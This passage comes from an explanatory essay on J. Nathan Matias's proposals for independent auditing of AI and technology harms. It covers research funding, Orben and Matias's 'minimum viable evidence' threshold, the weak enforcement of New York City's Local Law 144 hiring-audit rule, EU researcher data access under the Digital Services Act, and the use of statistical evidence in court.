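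The volunteers' judgement is easier to check. Researchers can give the same complaint to several readers and measure how often they disagree, or have outsiders re-read a random sample. These checks matter particularly when the labels train a model, because a misreading the volunteers share will spread to records none of them has read. Researchers can best use complaints to discover a harm and then a random sample to count it.

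Local knowledge is also hard to apply elsewhere. In *Khipus, Creativity, and Responsible Computing at Brown*, a post dated 2 December 2026, Matias (2026) argued that technologies and "safety schemes" designed to apply everywhere lose touch with local context, and that something is lost even when designers try to make them adaptable. He gave the khipu, the knotted cords on which Andean peoples kept records, as an example of a system that has lasted because it suits its setting.

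He does not resolve this tension, which is a problem for anyone evaluating a chatbot used in every country. Metaxa's abortion audit suggests a partial solution. Metaxa's team asked about the same subject across the country but judged each answer by the law of the state concerned. An average alone would have hidden the result for North Dakota. This method worked because laws are written down, but a community's experience of policing is much harder to turn into a standard for judging answers.

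### What outside audits cannot test

Audits of public systems also have limits that more volunteers would not remove. If an auditor tries a system *n* times and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure that happens once in a million uses would take about three million trials. An auditor can accept that uncertainty for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but if a failure could kill thousands of people, society cannot wait for it to turn up in ordinary use.

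Dangerous abilities are even harder to test from outside. If a public chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, the auditor learns that its safeguards worked, but not what the model could do without them. Outside auditors cannot query unreleased models, like those behind the break-ins of summer 2026.

Matias and Wright suggest testing recommendation algorithms on simulated readers before release, though they note that the results depend on how realistic the simulation is. These tests address feedback loops but would not show whether a model can find weaknesses in a bank's software. To test for that, evaluators need access to the model inside the company, as METR has had at Anthropic, and specialist skills that most communities lack. Affected people can still say which risks they are willing to bear, but they can't report from experience on a disaster that has not happened.

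### Who pays?

Even the audits that outsiders can do require money, data and legal protection. When Matias and his colleagues launched the Coalition for Independent Tech Research in 2022, they planned to defend researchers, write standards for ethics and privacy, lobby for better laws, and connect the engineers who build data-collection tools. They also set up a working group to increase total funding, because independent researchers were competing for far less money than the work required.

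Three years later the Coalition surveyed the field. Rebekah Tromble, one of its founders, announced the results in *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research*, a message to the AoIR mailing list for internet researchers. She reported that 60% of researchers faced barriers to essential data, 85% called funding their biggest challenge, and nearly 70% had experienced threats to their safety or security.

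The sample makes these percentages hard to generalise. According to CAAD's *Independent tech researchers are under pressure*, the report draws on interviews, surveys and case studies from nearly 500 researchers in 45 countries, so the number who answered each question may be fewer. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *The State of Independent Technology Research 2025* (2025) describes itself as "woven from the voices of Coalition members". People who join an organisation for embattled researchers are more likely than others to feel under pressure, but the survey would also have missed researchers who had already given up. The survey is good evidence that many people in the field have these problems, but only weak evidence of the exact proportion.

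The Coalition has since begun to organise the kind of research that Matias and Price recommend. Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Participatory AI Research Network* (2026) explains that the group started holding monthly meetings after more than a hundred people got in touch about the pair's paper. Members share methods and help with each other's projects. Matias told them about Turkopticon, a browser plug-in that lets workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rate the people who hire them. The workers contribute because the ratings help them choose jobs, and researchers gain data about Amazon's platform. This is a cheap way to recruit participants, but it works only where people need the data themselves.

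Monthly meetings cannot replace large research grants. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, another co-author of *Auditing AI*, is credited with proposing that AI companies give 3–5% of their research budgets to independent science. A company that spent $10 billion a year on research would contribute $300 million to $500 million, enough for roughly 470 to 780 National Institute of Mental Health project grants at the 2024 median amount.

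The model is the Human Genome Project, whose American funders set aside a similar share for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics. That money came from public agencies, which makes the comparison weaker than it looks. Even with public funding, Dolan, Lee and Cho question in their history of the programme whether science policy in the public interest can exist within a set-aside from the genome institute's own budget. Their worry, if fair, applies much more strongly to a company with products to sell than to a public institute.

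Company money can pay for independent research only if the companies cannot withhold it. People don't regard a university physicist as an employee of the firms whose taxes support the National Science Foundation, because no firm can cancel the grant over a result it dislikes. Company contributions to AI research would need the same protection. The law would have to set the amount, and someone other than the companies would have to choose the questions and the scientists. If a company chose either, it could reproduce what Matias and Epps call grantwashing on a far larger scale.

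Having a university or foundation between the company and the scientist may not be enough to keep the scientist independent. The Notre Dame–IBM Tech Ethics Lab was among the supporters of *Auditing AI*, according to the ESC Center's *Auditing AI Book Released*. That does not discredit the book, but under a strict rule against company money, readers would want to know who at the lab approved the support and whether IBM had any say.

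A public science agency is the most obvious body to distribute the money, since it already has procedures for expert review and could add affected people to its panels. It would still face pressure, though. Tromble's announcement says that researchers face retaliation from political actors as well as from the industry. A government courting AI companies could cut funding for an inconvenient programme as easily as a company could. Multi-year grants from several bodies would make it harder for either to stop a study once it had begun.

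## How does he think laws and courts should handle evidence of AI harm?

Matias wants governments and courts to act on evidence of harm sooner than they do now, and to stop companies from benefiting when that evidence is missing. He sets out this position most fully in an April 2025 *Science* article written with Amy Orben, a Cambridge psychologist who studies technology and young people's mental health.

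*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with Molly Russell, who died in 2017 at age 14. A London inquest attributed her death to "depression and the negative effects of online content". The psychiatrist who reviewed what the platforms had shown her reported losing sleep for weeks. Yet scientists still debate whether and how such technologies harm people.

The coroner and the scientists could both be right, because the coroner had to decide what contributed to one girl's death, while most researchers estimate effects across a population. The coroner still needed data, and Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* recounts that Molly's father had her phone, but technology companies took years to give the court data about her final months.

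Orben and Matias trace such delays to a cycle, according to the University of Cambridge's account of their article. A company releases a product to millions of people and spends too little on testing whether it is safe. The testing falls to universities and charities, which have a fraction of the company's money and often cannot get its data. They therefore take years to produce good evidence that the product caused a harm rather than merely coincided with it. Governments struggle to justify regulation without that evidence, and an unregulated company has even less reason to pay for safety research on its next product.

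The Cambridge account also mentions allegations that some executives would not put significant money into safety research until they saw causal evidence of harm, but would not pay for the studies that could produce that evidence.

The link between late evidence and stalled regulation is weaker than the other links in the argument. Governments sometimes act while scientists are still arguing, as Australia did when it barred under-16s from major social media platforms in December 2025. But such cases support another part of the argument, because a government that waits for proof and then loses patience may impose a sweeping remedy that nobody has tested.

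### Remedies borrowed from other industries

Orben and Matias propose incident registries where the public can report harms as they happen, modelled on programmes that collect reports of vehicle crashes and polluted waterways. Officials could also add a question about AI to records they already keep, such as those on deaths and domestic violence. Matias said that if nobody is compiling the evidence, "we gain nothing when people are told to mistrust their lived experience".

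Reports would contribute to a "Bad if true" list, which ranks possible harms by how serious they would be. The idea comes from "green chemistry", in which an independent body ranks chemical products by their potential for harm and so encourages manufacturers to develop safer ones. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, explains that the list would alert people to a possible harm without confirming it. Entries would move up or down the list, or be removed, as evidence arrived. Scientists could cite the list when applying for grants, and a start-up could begin designing a safer product before any regulator required one.

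Under the more original proposal, "minimum viable evidence", scientists and policymakers would set a threshold for how much evidence of harm they need before they start testing remedies. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts sitting as "science courts" could choose the threshold. If a company obstructed independent research and hid its own safety testing, the threshold would fall.

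Suppose parents report that a chatbot keeps distressed teenagers talking through the night. A panel considers a remedy in which the chatbot pauses long late-night conversations and offers a helpline number. Before the reports, the panel thought there was a 10% chance that the chatbot was making teenagers worse, or odds of 1 to 9. It thinks such reports are four times as likely if the harm is real as if it isn't, so the odds rise to 4 to 9, or about 31%. The panel normally starts testing remedies at 50%, but lowers that threshold to 20% if the company obstructs.

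One company opens its records. The panel waits while researchers study them, because 31% is below 50%. If the records are also four times as likely when the harm is real as when it isn't, the odds rise to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%, and a trial begins. If they are instead four times as likely when the harm isn't real, the probability falls back to 10% and the panel turns to something else.

Another company faces identical complaints but refuses to share anything. Its threshold drops to 20%, so the existing 31% is enough for the trial to begin at once. At present, that company could leave the figure at 31% for years and keep selling.

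Lowering the threshold makes sense even if the aim isn't to punish anyone. Waiting is justified only if better evidence is coming, which is unlikely when a company is obstructing research. But a lower threshold may not persuade every company to share its data. A company that knows its records look bad may prefer a month of compulsory helpline messages to giving plaintiffs material for a lawsuit. A company that refuses to share data will probably also refuse to install the remedy, so someone would need the legal power to order the trial.

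### False alarms and costly remedies

A lower threshold will produce more false alarms. Suppose 20 of 200 suspected harms are real, and the threshold lets through 18 of the real ones and 54 of the others. Researchers would then run 72 trials, three-quarters of them on problems that do not exist.

Orben and Matias answer that meeting the threshold permits people to test a remedy but doesn't establish that the product is harmful. That works well for a helpline message, which a company can show to a random half of its users for a month and then withdraw. It works less well if newspapers treat the list as a verdict, since readers may remember the alleged harm and forget that it hasn't been proven.

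Orben also argues that testing remedies can help to pinpoint harms. It can, but finding out whether a remedy works does not by itself establish what caused the harm. A helpline may help teenagers whose distress has nothing to do with the chatbot, and if the helpline fails, the chatbot may still have caused their distress.

Unreliable reports are a more practical problem. A rival could file false ones, and honest people can be mistaken about what caused their distress. Asking for transcripts would catch some of both. Even accurate reports are hard to interpret without knowing how many people use the product. If a chatbot has a million users, 500 reports amount to one user in 2,000, but if it has 500 million, they amount to one in a million. The company knows how many users it has, so a registry works much better alongside access to company data than as a substitute for it.

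The cost of a remedy should matter as much as the company's conduct. A simple rule is to try a remedy when

probability of harm × benefit if the harm is real > cost.

If a remedy would do ten units of good and impose a burden of one unit, a 10% chance of harm is about enough to justify it. If the burden is six units, the panel should require a 60% chance. Checking every adult's identity before they can use a chatbot imposes a far greater burden than showing a helpline number, and the users who bear it have not obstructed anyone. So a panel should be more willing to lower the threshold for reversible remedies that impose little burden than for those that impose a large one.

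Panels will also disagree. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, note that professional science organisations have reached different conclusions and made different recommendations about social media and adolescent mental health. A science court would not remove such disagreements, but it would let someone act before they were resolved.

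### When the product keeps changing

The comparisons with cars and chemicals have the same weakness as the one with food, because AI products keep changing. Two cars of the same model have the same brakes, so investigators can connect crashes in different cities and the manufacturer can recall the part. A chatbot may have changed by the time an investigator reads a complaint, and may never have behaved that way with anyone else. Matias acknowledges this and says that even a company's staff "may not fully understand the product at any one time".

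Ranking designs instead of products can address some of this, as Consumer Reports suggests when it describes "harmful designs" moving up and down the list. A category like "chatbots that remember earlier conversations with distressed users" can still apply after many updates. Registries would need to record the date, the version and, if possible, the conversation itself. Even then, nobody may be able to reproduce harms that arise from one user's history with one version.

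Crash data didn't make car companies cooperative either. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that manufacturers resisted safety rules by blaming drivers and pedestrians. An AI company can blame its users in the same way, and more plausibly, because a chatbot's answers depend on what people type.

### New York's missing audits

New York City has tried a law that relies on companies to publish evidence about themselves. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain software to screen people for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias each year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

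The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If software advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is grounds for further investigation. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and still comply with it.

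*Null Compliance* (2024), which Matias co-wrote, describes a search for these documents by 155 Cornell students in the autumn of 2023. The students checked 391 employers as a job-seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

The study found no published audit for about 95% of the employers, but this does not show that they all broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such software, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have hidden the report in an obscure part of its website, or commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it. It may also use the software but decide that the law doesn't apply, because the city's rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole factor, outweighs every other criterion or overrides other conclusions.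 Two employers could therefore use the same program while only one needs an audit.

The paper calls this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a breach, "null compliance". Compliance with the requirement to post audits was 100% if the law covered only the 18 employers that posted them, but under 5% if it covered all 391. When the team wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

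Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall short of that mark, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then withheld it. Employers with the worst results have the strongest reason to withhold them, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

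The sample leans towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. These limits do not explain away the problem with the law, because even a larger sample would not show which employers the law covers.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,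 NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. So the city relied on independent researchers to find its cases, and it checked only employers that had published an audit.

In its newsletter *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints*, the Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025) says the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing. This is how null compliance looks from inside the government. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It treated the lack of evidence as good news, although the law makes such evidence hard to get.

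Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, a research division, and priorities that include algorithmic decision-making. More inspectors will help, but they will still have to argue with employers over whether the law applies.

The study's main recommendation is to define the law's scope by what the software does. Any system that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, whatever the employer said about how it used the score. Employers would file audit reports in a standard format in one public repository. Lawmakers could go further and require employers to register any exemption they claim, which would show how many audits ought to exist.

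The paper also discusses a minimum impact ratio and a "safe harbour", which would protect employers from liability for publishing audits. A safe harbour might lead employers to publish audits they now withhold, but it could also leave a rejected applicant unable to sue despite having proof of bias. Orben and Matias's moving threshold suggests another approach, which would require an employer that published nothing to show why the law did not apply to it.

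A repository would not make the audits comparable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Access by right in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act takes the decision about scope away from the company. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 40 gives researchers rights to data from those services. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to national regulators for data that is not public. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding, and their project must concern "systemic risks" in the EU. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request for reasons of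 security or trade secrets, but cannot refuse it outright.

This comes close to what Matias wants, but it fits AI awkwardly because legislators wrote it for platforms and search engines. It may cover an AI feature inside a designated service, but it covers a stand-alone chatbot only if the Commission designates the chatbot as a kind of search engine or platform. ChatGPT's search feature is large enough, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for the six months to September 2025. Designation would still not give researchers access to unreleased models. The rules for non-public data also exclude most journalists and community scientists, whom Matias counts among independent researchers.

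A legal right also needs enforcing. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Statistics in court

The United States has no equivalent law, so courts do much of this work. *The Role Of Operational Data In Tech Platform Liability Suits* (Hinton, Javed and Sappenfield, 2026) calls litigation a "de facto substitute" for regulating the major platforms and points to jury awards against Meta and Google in March 2026. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Technology Design on Trial* counts hundreds of lawsuits over social media, AI and games.

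Matias and the legal scholar Jonathon Penney wrote *Science and Causality in Technology Litigation* (2025) to help judges and lawyers use science in technology cases. The article followed a January 2024 CAT Lab workshop for researchers and litigators. In Iyer's summary (*Bridging the Gap Between Litigation and Science*, 2025), the basic difficulty is that cases concern individuals while statistics describe patterns. In *McCleskey v. Kemp*, for example, the Supreme Court rejected statistical evidence of racial discrimination in death sentences because a general pattern could not prove discrimination in one man's case.

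The same difficulty could defeat a claim against an AI company. Take again the imaginary chatbot that raises its users' yearly risk of a mental-health crisis from 1% to 1.5%. Of 10,000 users, 150 will have a crisis, and 100 of them would have had one anyway. On the statistics alone, the chance that the chatbot caused any particular crisis is

(150 − 100) / 150 = 1/3.

American civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. All 150 people could therefore lose, even though the company had caused 50 crises.

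Matias and Penney propose building a chain of evidence, as environmental litigators do. One expert shows that the product can cause this kind of harm, and another shows what happened to this person. A transcript in which a chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking medication could raise the probability that the chatbot caused that person's harm well above a third. The records in the Russell case mattered so much for the same reason.

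The article offers seven such sets of tools. In one, Matias and Penney distinguish finding the cause of a past event from predicting the effect of a change, and recommend combining trials, natural comparisons and simulations. In another, they suggest audit studies for discrimination, since no experiment can change a job applicant's sex to see what the employer would have done. They also want courts to consider whether a company avoided research that might have revealed harm, or ignored what its own staff found. Like minimum viable evidence, this would make it less profitable for companies to remain ignorant of harm.

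They tell scientists not to make general claims without a systematic review, which gathers and weighs all the research on a question. They also warn that companies can delay accountability for decades by commissioning more research. This advice can conflict when a new AI product has too few studies to review, and a judge would have to decide whether to wait for more.

Unlike any registry or panel, a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. But lawyers tend to bring in scientists only after defining the case, when it may be too late to ask for the most useful records.

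Finally, Matias and Penney propose that courts use money from rulings and settlements to create funds for industry-independent research. This would avoid the problem with grantwashing, because the company would pay for research without choosing the questions. But plaintiffs' lawyers also gain from some findings, so neither side should pick the scientists. The funds might also reduce what injured people receive. If a court put 1% of a $500 million settlement into research, the $5 million would pay for about eight median-sized federal mental-health grants. The money would become available only after the harm had happened and a plaintiff had won or settled.
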